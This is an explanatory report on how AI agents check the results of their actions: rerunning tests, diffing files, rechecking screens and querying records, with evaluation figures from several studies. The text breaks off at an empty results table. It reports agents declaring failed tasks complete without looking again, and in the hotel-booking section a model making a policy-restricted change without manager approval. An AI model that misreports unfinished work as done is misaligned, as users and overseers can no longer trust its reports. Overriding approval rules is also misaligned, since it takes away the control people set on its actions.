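# How AI Agents Check the Effects of Their Actions

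## Why an agent looks again after it acts

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. The tools let it edit files, run programs, click through web pages and change records in remote services. After acting, the agent can observe the environment again (a read-back) and compare what it finds with what it intended. Agents need read-backs because a tool's reply is only a message about the action, and the message can be wrong, incomplete or missing.

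### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt contains the user's request, instructions and a list of the available tools. The model responds with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness, the program around the model, runs the call, appends the output (the agent's observation) to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. The full sequence of actions and observations in one run is called a trajectory.

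One of Bolin's sample final messages is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". This message ends the loop whether or not the file exists, because the basic cycle has no step that checks for it. Any check has to be another tool call. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, the user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, sees all three pass and writes its final message. Without the second test run, the trajectory would still be valid and the final message could be the same. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* includes checking in its definition of the loop (gather context, act, check the work, repeat if needed, respond), but this describes what a good agent does. A harness can force a check, but many do not.

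An AI agent in a support department might have to update a customer's email address in their record and send one confirmation message to the new address. This takes two tool calls, one to the customer database and one to a mail service, and either can go wrong in ways that the tool's reply does not show.

### Acknowledgement and effect

The acknowledgement is what a tool returns about an action: "success", an error, or nothing before a timeout. The effect is the change the action made. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) represents a tool call as a tuple (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r is the response, and S and S′ are the states of the world before and after the action. It defines a tool as atomic if r accurately represents the change from S to S′, so that the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails.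 An agent using an atomic tool would have no reason to look again. Many remote services are not atomic, which leaves four possibilities for the address update.

| | The address changed | The address did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool reports success** | Reported and real: the agent can go on | Reported but not real: the agent goes on with a wrong record |
| **The tool reports an error or nothing** | Real but not reported: a repeat may do the work twice | Neither: the agent has to try again or give up |

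Amazon's mail service, SES, provides a documented case of "reported but not real". It keeps a list of addresses that have bounced earlier messages or whose recipients have complained about them. If the reason an address is listed matches the account's settings, SES "accepts the message, but doesn't send it", according to AWS's *Using the Amazon SES account-level suppression list*, so the agent sees an ordinary acceptance even though the customer gets no mail. In a smaller case, graham.wells reported in *Unable to update email address via Users API*, on a forum for developers who use the video-call service Zoom, that a request to change a user's address returned HTTP 200, the standard code for success, but left the address unchanged. A Zoom employee replied that the request needed the PATCH method instead of PUT. Partial success belongs in the same cell of the table, because a service may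 apply half of a compound change and still return 200.

"Real but not reported" is the harder case for an agent. The server carries out the request, but the client stops waiting before the reply arrives. To the agent, this looks the same as a request that was lost on the way to the server. A lost request needs to be repeated, but repeating one that the server carried out sends the customer a second email. Reasoning about the timeout can't settle which happened, but reading the state often can, so Mansoor and colleagues place a check before every retry.

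The difference between delivering a message and having it acted on mattered long before language models. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) observed that the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered, but that applications had little use for these acknowledgements. An application needs to know whether the computer at the other end acted on the message, which only the program at that end can confirm. Their main example is a file transfer between two computers, in which the disk, the copying software, the memory, the network or either machine may fail during the transfer. They propose that the receiving program read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and send it for comparison with the checksum of the original.

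Making every step reliable does not remove the need for that last comparison, as Saltzer and colleagues show with a case from M.I.T. A network there checked each packet on every hop between gateways, but one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its memory, where no checksum protected it. Programmers who trusted the network sent an operating system's source files through it many times. Some files were corrupted, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings. Saltzer and colleagues still consider reliable steps worth having, because they reduce how often the final check fails and the transfer has to start over. Similarly, better acknowledgements make an agent's read-back less likely to find an error, but the agent still needs to do it.

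Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, model the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent cannot see the environment's true state directly. It receives partial observations, uses them to update a belief state, and acts on that belief. In their example, the action "turn off lights" has a 90% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of leaving the lights on because of network delays or system errors. Suppose the controller replies "command received" in both cases. The reply carries no information about the lights, so the agent should still estimate a 90% chance that they are off. Reading the lamp's actual status would move that estimate close to 100% or 0%. The difference hardly matters for one lamp, but over twenty independent actions of this kind, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9 to the twentieth power,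 or about 12%.

### Postconditions and the three answers

A check needs a statement to test. The postcondition of an action is a statement about the environment that must be true if the action did what was intended. Mansoor and colleagues define it as a yes-or-no function of the state after the action: C(S′) = 1 if all the expected effects are fully and correctly present in S′, and C(S′) = 0 otherwise. For an agent that enters an invoice into a table, their postcondition has three parts:

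C(S′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number matches the request] ∧ [its amount matches the request]

∧ means "and". A check that tested only the first part would pass even if the row were only half written. For the support agent's first action, the function would check whether this customer's record lists the new address as the one the company writes to.

Mansoor and colleagues point out that software cannot infer the function from the tool call alone, because the function encodes what the action was for, and they wrote theirs by hand for each task. A general-purpose agent usually has no such function in advance, so the model works out from the user's request what should be true. This makes checks easy to produce, but a misreading of the request can end up in both the action and the check. If the agent has misread the new address, it will write the wrong one, read it back and find that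 the two match.

C(S′) is always 0 or 1, but the agent cannot always tell which, so a read-back has three possible results: the postcondition holds, it does not hold, or the answer is unknown. The answer is unknown when the read fails, when a page is still loading, or when the service may be returning an older copy of the record. The agent continues if the postcondition holds, and repairs the work or repeats the action if it does not. If the answer is unknown, the agent can wait and read again, or tell the user that the outcome is still unknown. Reading again is safe as long as the check changes nothing, which Mansoor and colleagues require of every verifier.

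*Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) uses the same three answers for agents that move around and handle physical objects. It starts from the principle that "Issuing an action does not establish progress". After each attempt at navigation or manipulation, a verifier receives the request, the expected state and images from just before and just after the action. If the agent has tried to shut off a faucet and the images show that the water has stopped, they support completion. If the water still runs, the shutoff stays unresolved and recovery begins. If the images are ambiguous, the agent's memory records the outcome as unconfirmed, and later observations can still change that record. A system with only two answers would have to treat ambiguous cases as either successes or failures, so it would either accept unconfirmed work or redo work that may be finished.

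### One action and the whole task

A postcondition can cover a single action or the whole task, and a task can fail even if every action in it succeeds. According to the documentation for Zendesk, a customer-service platform, a call that updates a user with a new email address returns 200 OK, but it adds the address as a secondary one and leaves the primary address in place. Changing the primary address takes a separate call. Suppose the support agent makes the update in Zendesk and finds the new address on the customer's profile. It then sends the confirmation to the primary address, and the mail service delivers it. Both calls worked as documented, but the message went to the mailbox that the customer has abandoned. A check on the whole task would verify that exactly one confirmation went to the new address.

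A task can also fail because the agent changes too much. In the same Zendesk interface, a request that sets a user's organization also removes every other organization associated with that user. An agent that only checks whether the organization field matches the value it sent will miss the lost memberships. Salesforce's engineers, describing their benchmark CRMAgentBench, say they would verify a refund by inspecting the billing system rather than the chat transcript. They would check whether the invoice changed, whether the refund completed and whether anything else changed that should not have.

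Developers who grade agents also distinguish between what an agent says and the state of its environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the environment. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For web shopping, the grader checks that the shop has the order, because a confirmation page alone does not establish this. The grader can query the database directly, but the agent has only the tools it was given and may have to rely on the confirmation page to check the whole task.

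Agents sometimes fail to use evidence that is in plain view. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes two cases in which a browser agent sends the user a final answer that the current page contradicts. In one of them, the page displays an explicit "pending" status. The paper attributes both failures to a lack of checking after the action, rather than to perception or planning alone. Both were chosen from cases in which the agent had scored zero, so they don't show how common the failure is.

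*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes the habits of agents that succeed at tasks such as changing settings on a device. After enabling captions, successful agents opened a caption preview, and after configuring notifications, they sent a test alert. They looked for the effect in the app where the user would notice it, rather than stopping at the setting. This comparison of successful and failed runs does not establish how much the checking contributed, because agents that check may simply be more capable in general.

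### Missed errors and false alarms

A check can pass incorrect work (a missed error) or report an error in correct work (a false alarm).

| | The check passes | The check reports an error |
|---|---|---|
| **The work is right** | Correct pass | False alarm |
| **The work is wrong** | Missed error | Error found |

In Mansoor and colleagues' setting, missed errors come from incomplete postconditions, such as one that tests only whether a row exists. False alarms come from reads that return the old value after an update has taken effect, which leads the agent to conclude that the update failed. After a missed error, the agent reports unfinished work as finished, and the user may not find out until much later. After a false alarm, the agent repeats an action that had already succeeded, which is harmless when it overwrites a file with the same contents but harmful when it makes a payment.

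A check should be judged by both the share of failures it finds and the share of correct actions it flags, since a check that always passes never raises a false alarm but finds no failures. How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on how often actions fail. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 record updates fail, and a check finds 80% of the failures but also flags 2% of the correct updates. It finds 40 failures, misses 10, and flags 19 of the 950 correct updates, so almost a third of its 59 alarms are false. If only 5 of the 1,000 updates had failed, the same check would find 4 of them and raise about 20 false alarms. An agent that repeated the action after every alarm would then mostly be repeating updates that had already succeeded.

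Checking can be unnecessary when tools are reliable, and some agents have learned to do less of it. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gives an agent a memory of lessons from its earlier runs. One lesson, for file operations, is to trust an explicit confirmation such as "removed" and to look again only if the reply is ambiguous, reports an error, or there is specific evidence of a failure. The lesson is based on runs in which the agent listed a folder's contents after each copy or deletion that had already reported success. The advice is reasonable for a local file system, where the program that reports the deletion has also carried it out. But if an agent followed it when using the mail service that accepts messages it will not send, the customer would not receive a confirmation.

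Whether an agent should look again therefore depends on what its checks catch, how many extra tool calls and how much time they take, and how often they raise false alarms. In the basic loop, the model chooses whether to read back the result of its action, so it also matters whether training teaches it to do so habitually.

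## Checking code, files, screens and records

Agents mostly check their actions by rerunning a build or tests, re-reading a file, looking at a screen again, or querying a record. How much these checks can establish depends on how much of the environment the agent can observe. A coding agent can run the program it has just changed, but an agent using an online shop may see only the part of the page that fits on the screen.

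### Rerunning a build or tests

Suppose an agent has to fix a function that calculates invoice totals. It runs a test for that function and sees it fail, edits the code, builds the program if the language requires it, and runs the same test again. If the test now passes, the agent runs the rest of the test suite to check whether the edit broke anything else. After each run, it reads the printed output and the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends (0 normally means success).

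A successful build shows that the compiler could parse the code and, in many languages, that the types fit together. It does not show that the totals are right, because building a program does not run the function. A test runs the function on particular inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a pass shows that the function gives the expected results for those inputs on that machine. The failing run before the edit is also evidence, because a test that already passed cannot show that the fix did anything.

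Tests check only the code they run. Althoubi (2026) points out in *Look Before You Leap* that after an edit corrupts a file, a test still passes if it does not cover the corrupted region. If the agent misunderstood the request, any tests it wrote may repeat the mistake.

An exit code can mislead, like any other acknowledgement. Some test runners return 0 when they find no tests to run. An agent may also shorten long output with a command like `make test | tail -20`, which prints only the last 20 lines. By default, the Bash shell returns the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even if the tests failed. An agent can avoid both mistakes by reading how many tests ran and how many failed.

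Many shell commands have no test. Althoubi tried checking commands before they ran, using 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools, four-fifths of them deliberately invalid. Confirming that the syntax was valid and that the program existed caught half of the invalid commands without flagging any valid ones. Also comparing each command's options with the tool's help text caught 95.8% of the invalid commands, but flagged 10.0% of the valid ones because the software had failed to extract some real options from the help text. The check typically takes under three milliseconds. It doesn't show whether a valid command did what the agent wanted, so an agent that has deleted a folder still needs to list what remains.

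### Re-reading or diffing a file

After editing a file, an agent can reread it or request a diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions. The diff also shows what the edit removed, which is easy to overlook when rereading the file.

How much an agent needs this check depends partly on how its editing tool finds the place to change. In a second experiment, Althoubi applied 640 edits to 224 real Python files. For each edit, Althoubi decided in advance what the correct final file should be and wrote the edit in several formats. Some formats quote the code around the change, while others give only line numbers or the name of a function. Althoubi then changed the original file's indentation, or inserted or deleted lines above the target, as might happen if something else modified the file after the agent had read it. Each trial ended in a correct edit, a refusal that the agent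 could see, or a silent failure, in which the tool changed the wrong place without raising an error.

Edits by line number all worked on unchanged files. When the lines had shifted by one, none worked, and they silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits by function name changed the wrong function in 12.7% of cases even in unchanged files, because some files contained two functions with the same name. Exact search-and-replace, which quotes the old text, never failed silently. It rejected most edits to altered files and made 17.6% correctly. Approximate matching raised that share to 97.7%, with 2.3% silent failures, but silent failures rose to 39.3% when one edit changed several places.

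An invented example shows why the line-number errors are hard to notice. An agent reads these lines and decides to raise the tax rate to 7% by replacing line 12:

```python
11      subtotal = sum(prices)
12      rate = 0.05
13      return subtotal * (1 + rate)
```

Before the edit arrives, another process adds an import at the top of the file, which moves everything down by one line. The tool replaces line 12 as requested and reports success. The file now reads:

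```python
12      rate = 0.07
13      rate = 0.05
14      return subtotal * (1 + rate)
```

The edit has deleted the subtotal and left the old rate in force. Several natural read-backs would miss this.

| Read-back | What the agent observes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the file has a new modification time | It does | Missed error |
| Search for `rate = 0.07` | One match | Missed error |
| Read line 12 again | Exactly the new text | Missed error |
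| Check the syntax | Valid Python | Missed error |
| Run tests that never call this function | All pass | Missed error |
| Read the whole function | Two rates and no subtotal | Error found |
| Diff against the version just before the edit | The subtotal line has gone | Error found |
| Run a test that calls this function | It crashes because `subtotal` has no value | Error found |

The first three read-backs in the table confirm only that the tool wrote something, or that the new text is where the agent asked for it. The agent asked for the wrong position, so a useful check has to include the surrounding lines. The diff is the most general of these checks because it works without a test and would also show damage elsewhere in the file. It needs a copy from immediately before the edit, since a comparison with an older version would also show any changes others had made since then.

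Reading a file shows what is on disk, but a program that uses the file may not have loaded the new version. A web server that reads its configuration only at startup will keep the old settings until it restarts. A diff also cannot show whether a new value, such as a rate of 7%, is correct.

Althoubi argues for checking before an edit takes effect because later checks, such as tests, a reviewing model or a human reviewer, use a lot of resources and can miss silent failures. This argument is weaker against a diff, which takes one more tool call and would expose the error in the example. Still, checking first prevents the damage. Althoubi's own editing tool refuses any edit whose surrounding text it cannot match clearly. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only about half of the single-place edits to altered files. A refusal does little harm if the agent can read the file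 again and send a corrected edit.

The 99.1% figure is the rate of corruption once a file has shifted. The experiment introduced the shifts artificially and did not measure how often they happen in practice, so the figure is not an error rate for working agents. An agent would rarely have this problem if it always read a file immediately before editing it and no other process was writing to the file.

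### Looking at a screen again after a click

An agent that works through a graphical interface can take a screenshot or read the interface tree, a structured list of the elements on the page with their labels and states (such as "checked" or "disabled"). To check a click carefully, the agent decides what it expects to see before clicking, waits for the page to respond, then observes the page again and compares it with the expectation. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) builds this check into an agent called VeriGUI. At each step, its model produces its reasoning, a verification judgment, an action and the action's expected effect, so that it can compare the screen with that prediction.

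This kind of check can show that a dialog opened, a text field contains the right address or a box is ticked. It shows what the interface displayed when the agent looked, which may differ from what the application has stored.

If an agent takes a screenshot too soon after a click, it sees the old page and may conclude that a successful click failed. Waiting a fixed number of seconds helps only if the page loads within that time, so it is safer to wait for the specific element the click should produce, such as an order number. An agent can also conclude that a failed action succeeded, because some interfaces show a change before the server has confirmed it.

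A view may also omit the part of the interface that matters. The relevant field may be further down the page, in a closed menu or behind a pop-up window. Interface trees often include elements that are off the screen, but they can leave out text that an application draws as an image. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traced 88 of 335 failures to observations that did not match the live interface. In the desktop agent Clevrr-Computer, the tool that describes the screen always reports a size of 1920 by 1080 pixels. On a display of any other size, the agent works out where to click from the wrong dimensions, and taking another screenshot does not correct them.

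A click that changes nothing is especially hard to interpret. It may have landed on the edge of a button that does not respond, the page may still be loading, or the click may have been correct. *OSExpert* (2026), which trains agents by having them explore software, includes the case of a click that should open a sidebar that is already open. The screen stays the same, but the click still counts as reasonable. Checking whether the screen changed would raise a false alarm here, and a second click would close the sidebar if the same button opens and closes it. Checking whether the sidebar is open gives the right answer whether or not the click did anything.

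Agents do not always notice when an action has had no effect. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by recording agents at work and stopping at important steps, such as switching from one colleague's chat to another's. It replaced the observation after the action with the one from before it, so that the action appeared to have failed, and asked a model for the next step. A second model, o4-mini, judged whether the response took account of the failure. The tested models carried on as if the action had worked in 20.5% to 56.4% of responses, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lowest and two Llama models tied for the highest.

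The consequences can be serious. In one of the recorded runs, an agent had to contact several colleagues about invalid passwords. It tried to switch from Mike Chen's chat to Mark Johnson's, but the switch failed and the agent sent Mark's information to Mike.

In these tests the agent already had a fresh observation that showed the failure, so another screenshot would have added nothing. The agent did not compare the page with what it expected to see. The exact rates are less certain, because o4-mini agreed with human annotators on only 75.6% of a sample from the whole benchmark. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

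An agent may read the screen accurately and still not know whether its work was saved. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that agents using graphical interfaces often relied on visible feedback and stopped without checking exported files or saved state. To check an exported report, an agent can list the destination folder and open the file. If the result is in a remote database, the agent has to query the record.

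### Querying a record after an update

After updating a record, the agent uses the record's identifier to read it again through a reading tool. It checks that every field it meant to change has the intended value and that the other fields kept their old values. If the task involves several records, such as a booking and a support ticket, it repeats this for each one. The check shows what the service returns for those records at that moment, though some services may return an older copy. It does not cover records the agent did not read.

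Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who asks for a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. The agent looks up the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. Reading that field would have revealed the error before the traveller reached the hotel.

ThinkingBox is a test environment for this kind of work, with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and a consulting firm's IT and HR support. Every attempt starts from the same records. The agent talks to a simulated user, who gives details such as a booking reference only when asked. It changes records through a fixed set of tools. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the final database with the expected one, and any wrong, missing or extra change fails the attempt.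 For 30 tasks, a model also checks the agent's final message, for example to see whether it told the traveller that a quiet room was not guaranteed.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, passing 66.50% of its attempts, and passed 241 tasks every time. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once (476) but passed only 68 on all 20 attempts. Microsoft later tested Claude Opus 5.5 under the same protocol and reported the results in *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*. The model passed 67.16% of its attempts and also passed 241 tasks every time.

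Most of the failures would have been hard to spot from the conversation. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 of the models. In 67.24% of them, the agent called at least one tool that changes records, got no explicit error from its last tool call, and ended with a message that signalled completion. The final database differed from the expected one in 98.95% of all the failures. A field had the wrong value in 77.61%, the agent had made an extra change in 43.30%, and a required change was missing in 25.36%. These figures overlap because one attempt can go wrong in several ways. Wrong values were about three times as common as missing changes, so checking only whether a record exists would probably miss many errors.

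A check has to test the specific change that was requested. In one failed attempt, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked an agent for write access. The agent called the tool that grants access, which returned an error because the employee already had access to that application. In the access record, `has_access` was true and `access_level` was `read_only`, so a check of `has_access` alone afterward would have passed even though the employee still could not write.

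A query cannot show whether the agent should have made a change. In another task, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy allows this only with a manager's approval. Microsoft reports that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. Querying the booking afterwards would only have confirmed that the model had booked the room it intended to. The failure counts do not separate wrong decisions like this from updates that went wrong, so they do not show how many failures a query would have caught. The agents could have checked the records, since every domain offered more tools for reading records than for changing them.

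When a task involves several devices, the agent also has to work out where to check. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *DevicesWorld*, built 6,140 tasks across Android phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home. An agent might have to read an appointment on a phone, write a file on a desktop and schedule the heating. On a fixed subset of the tasks, the best of five systems completed 12.5%. In 58.3% of the failed runs, the agent declared the task complete, and in the rest it ran out of steps or time.

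Li, Geng and colleagues assigned each false declaration to one main category:

- **Wrong content:** The file, record or device setting exists, but its fields, values or parameters are wrong. This was the largest category for every system, at 40.9% to 58.0% of its false declarations. Examples include a spreadsheet with missing columns and an incomplete scheduled task.
- **Several devices unfinished:** The agent has worked on all the relevant devices, but conditions on at least two of them remain unmet (25.7% overall).
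- **No confirmation that the result persisted:** The agent clicks "save" or "send" and declares completion without looking again, and the file or message does not exist. GPT-5.5 had the highest share, at 19.7%.
- **A forgotten part of the task:** The agent never attempts one of the required results. The highest share was 20.4%, for UFO³, a system that divides a task among several agents.
- **The wrong place:** The agent produces the result on the wrong device or in the wrong folder. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest share, at 11.0%.

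Each category needs a different read-back. Reopening a file or message shows whether it was saved, but an agent that checks only this will miss wrong content, which is more common. Li, Geng and colleagues observed that agents often confirmed only that a file existed, that a command had succeeded or that a scheduled task had appeared. To find a wrong parameter, the agent has to compare the stored values with the request. To find an omitted result or one on the wrong phone, it has to go through the request item by item and look on each device the user named.

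Phones and desktops send the agent new observations as it works, but a smart home reports the full state of its devices only if the agent asks for it. An agent that schedules the heating for 7 a.m. therefore needs a separate query to confirm the device, the action and the time. That query confirms the schedule, but the agent needs a later reading to establish that the heating came on.

The table below matches common actions with the strongest read-back that usually needs only a few extra tool calls. The matches are inferences from the cases above, and the best choice depends on which tools the agent has.

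| Action | Strongest cheap read-back | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | Rerun a test that failed before the edit, then the existing suite, and read how many tests ran | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Edit a file | Diff it against the version from immediately before the edit | Whether the new text is right and whether running programs have loaded it |
| Create or export a file | Open it at the requested location and compare its contents with the request | Whether other programs can use it |
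| Move or delete files | List the source and destination folders | Changes in other folders |
| Click a button or switch | Wait for the expected element, then read its state | Whether the application saved the change |
| Submit a form or save a setting | Reload the page and read the saved values | Whether the page shows an older copy |
| Update a record | Query it by its identifier and compare both the changed fields and those that should have stayed the same | Changes to other records and whether policy allowed the update |
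| Send a message | Open the sent message and check the recipient and text | Whether it arrived |
| Control or schedule a device | Query the device's state or the full schedule | Whether a scheduled action will run |

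## How often agents check and how many errors they find

A read-back helps only if the agent does one and it exposes the error. To measure how often each happens, researchers need to know whether the work was correct when the agent checked it, but most benchmarks grade only the end of a run. An agent that fixed its mistake therefore scores the same as one that made none. If a run fails, the agent may not have checked, may have missed the error, or may have found it but been unable to repair it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases for ten agents that work through a command line.

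### Grading a solution before the agent repairs it

The ten agents attempted the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, three times each. They used different models in the same harness, Terminus-2, which gives the model a single terminal and asks it for an analysis, a plan and a sequence of shell commands at each turn. Luo and colleagues then analysed the recorded runs in four steps:

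1. Three language models read each run and mark the tool call that first completed a solution. The solution may be wrong, but it has to attempt the whole task, so a plan or a stub does not count.
2. The same models decide whether the agent then checked this solution, and whether the output showed an error, no error or nothing usable.
3. Software starts a fresh copy of the environment and repeats the agent's commands up to the marked tool call. This recreates the first solution as it stood before any repair.
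4. The benchmark's official grader tests the recreated solution. Luo and colleagues compare this grade with the result of the agent's own check and with the grade for the finished run.

In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It filled in the two missing steps and ran the compiler, which rejected a line. The agent rewrote the line, and the second compilation succeeded. The official grader fails the first version and passes the last one, so the run counts as a wrong first solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

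Luo and colleagues define a check broadly, as any action that obtains outside evidence about at least one requirement of the task. Running tests, compiling a program and listing a folder to see whether a file exists all qualify, but remarking that the code looks correct does not. The result covers only the checks between the first solution and the first repair. If the output of a check shows an error, such as a printed file that plainly contradicts the task, the judging models record it even if the agent overlooks it at first.

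| Question | Average | Range across the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the agent check its first complete solution? | 99.53% | 98.05% to 100% |
| If the solution was wrong, how often did the check show an error? | 61.43% | 48.92% to 71.52% |
| If the check showed an error, how often was the solution wrong? | 92.65% | 85.47% to 98.69% |
| If the solution was right, how often did it pass the check? | 90.25% | 86.75% to 93.11% |
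| If the solution passed, how often was it right? | 51.52% | 29.75% to 67.32% |
| If the check exposed a real error, how often was the final solution right? | 49.36% | 23.65% to 75.68% |

The agents almost always checked, and when a check showed an error, there usually was one. But the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions, and almost half of the solutions that passed were wrong. Continuing to work after the first solution still raised average accuracy from 31.93% to 57.34% by the end of the run, and every agent gained at least 14.6 percentage points.

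Agents with better first solutions did not find a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 got 49.24% of its first solutions right, and its checks exposed 49.60% of the wrong ones. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 12.02% right but exposed 69.75% of its errors. This is probably because stronger models avoid the mistakes that a quick test would reveal, so their remaining errors are harder to find. If so, an agent with a low detection rate may still check carefully.

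Language models labelled the runs, so these figures are not accurate to two decimal places. On 20 runs with labels that people had reviewed and corrected, the three judging models got all the labels right in 76.67% to 86.67% of cases. They agreed exactly on where the first solution appeared in 74.29% of the runs that all three had labelled, and a majority vote settled most of the rest. The replays were more dependable, with 98.00% producing a valid grade. Labelling errors could shift the detection rate by several percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain why agents check almost every solution yet detect only about 61% of the wrong ones.

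### Why a pass is weak evidence

How much a pass says about a solution depends on how likely the solution was to be right before the check. Let b be the share of first solutions that are correct. Correct solutions pass 90.25% of the time, so correct solutions that pass make up 0.9025b of the total. Checks expose 61.43% of wrong solutions and let the other 38.57% through, so wrong solutions that pass make up 0.3857(1 − b). (This counts the few checks with no usable result as passes.) The chance that a solution is correct, given that it passed, is therefore:

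P(correct given pass) = 0.9025b / (0.9025b + 0.3857(1 − b))

The same reasoning gives the chance that an error signal is right. Wrong solutions that fail the check make up 0.6143(1 − b) of the total, and correct ones that fail make up at most 0.0975b.

| Share of first solutions that are correct (b) | Chance that a passed solution is correct | Chance that a reported error is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
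| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

At b = 0.3, close to the average in the study, a pass raises the chance that the solution is correct from 30% to about 50%. At b = 0.8, a pass raises it from 80% to about 90%, so most of that confidence comes from the agent's skill at the task. Either way, a pass multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 0.9025/0.3857, or about 2.3. An error signal is stronger evidence and divides the odds by about 6.

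As with the rare record failures described earlier, the better the work, the larger the share of error signals that are false alarms. At b = 0.95, three out of four are false. An agent that is usually right should therefore investigate a reported error before rewriting its solution.

The table assumes that a check finds the same share of errors at every level of b, but the stronger agents in the study missed a larger share of their own errors. With GPT-5.5's own rates, a pass at b = 0.8 gives an 88% chance of a correct solution instead of 90%. An agent also can't make up for a weak check by repeating it. Two passes would raise the chance of a correct solution from 30% to about 70% if the checks were independent, but running the same test twice on the same code usually adds no information.

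### From finding an error to fixing it

After detecting an error, agents reached a correct final solution only about half the time. Across the ten agents, those that repaired more of their detected errors also had higher final accuracy (a correlation of 0.98). Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of how much recovery matters, and they train smaller models on a stronger model's checks and repairs. The correlation does not show that better repairs caused all of the difference in accuracy, because a repaired solution counts as a correct final solution by definition, and a model that is good at solving tasks is probably also good at repairing errors.

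The published rates also show that agents correct some errors that their first checks miss. Multiplying each agent's share of wrong first solutions by its detection and repair rates gives its gain from errors it detected and then repaired. On average, these errors account for about 18.5 of the 25.4 points gained. The other seven or so must come from wrong solutions that the first checks missed but the agent corrected later. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, detected and repaired errors account for only about 20 of the 36.5 points gained. These estimates are rough because the rates cover slightly different sets of runs, but they mean that agents eventually correct more errors than the 61.43% detection rate suggests.

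Agents that work in browsers and desktop applications also correct errors without visibly diagnosing them. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,259 runs containing 1,403 errors. Two language models marked where each error began and whether the agent resolved it without outside help, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%). In 553 of these, the agent acknowledged the problem or took a step clearly aimed at correcting it. In the other 172, the error disappeared as the agent continued the task. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, and then choose the right product.

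In one run on an airline's website, the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. Even though it recognized the mistake on the next step, it took three more steps to reopen the site and resume the search.

Agents recovered from errors more often in the computer-use tasks (659 of 1,202 errors) than in a separate set of web tasks (66 of 201). The two sets used different models and harnesses. The web recordings also lacked screenshots, so they contained less evidence of recovery. All the models date from early 2026 or before, so the rates may not hold for current models.

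### Robot agents that declare success without looking again

Agents that control robots show a very different pattern. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra on 30 manipulation tasks, such as setting a table or lining up dominoes. Each agent attempted every task through 13 interfaces, ranging from commands for individual joints to short Python programs. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up or ran out of turns or time. A separate scorer then decided from the recorded movements whether the task had succeeded, without telling the agent.

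In simulation, Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed runs by claiming it had completed the task, and Codex ended 70.9% of its failed runs that way. In a follow-up analysis of 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues found that Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without observing again first, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way.

The agents often had the evidence they needed to detect their failures. Whenever an agent moved an arm, the harness returned new images from every camera. Bai and colleagues gave the last images from each run to GPT-6 Astra in a fresh context and asked whether the task had succeeded. It recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's, while accepting more than 95% of each agent's true ones. Codex was running the same model, so the model could often see failures that it had not acted on as an agent. In one case, Codex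 reported placing four dominoes upright in a chain and mentioned that one had fallen. The fallen domino broke the chain, but Codex still declared the task complete.

The shares of visible failures apply only to tasks whose result shows in a final image. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks they could not judge from the images, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent solved.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether checking individual actions would help. Their software used the robot's state and its camera measurements to decide whether each grasp or placement had worked. It agreed with human labels in 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. They compared three versions of the interface in 60 runs each. One had no added check, one reported failed actions to the agent, and one also retried them automatically. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

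| Version | Successful runs | Failed runs | Failed runs that the agent declared complete |
|---|---|---|---|
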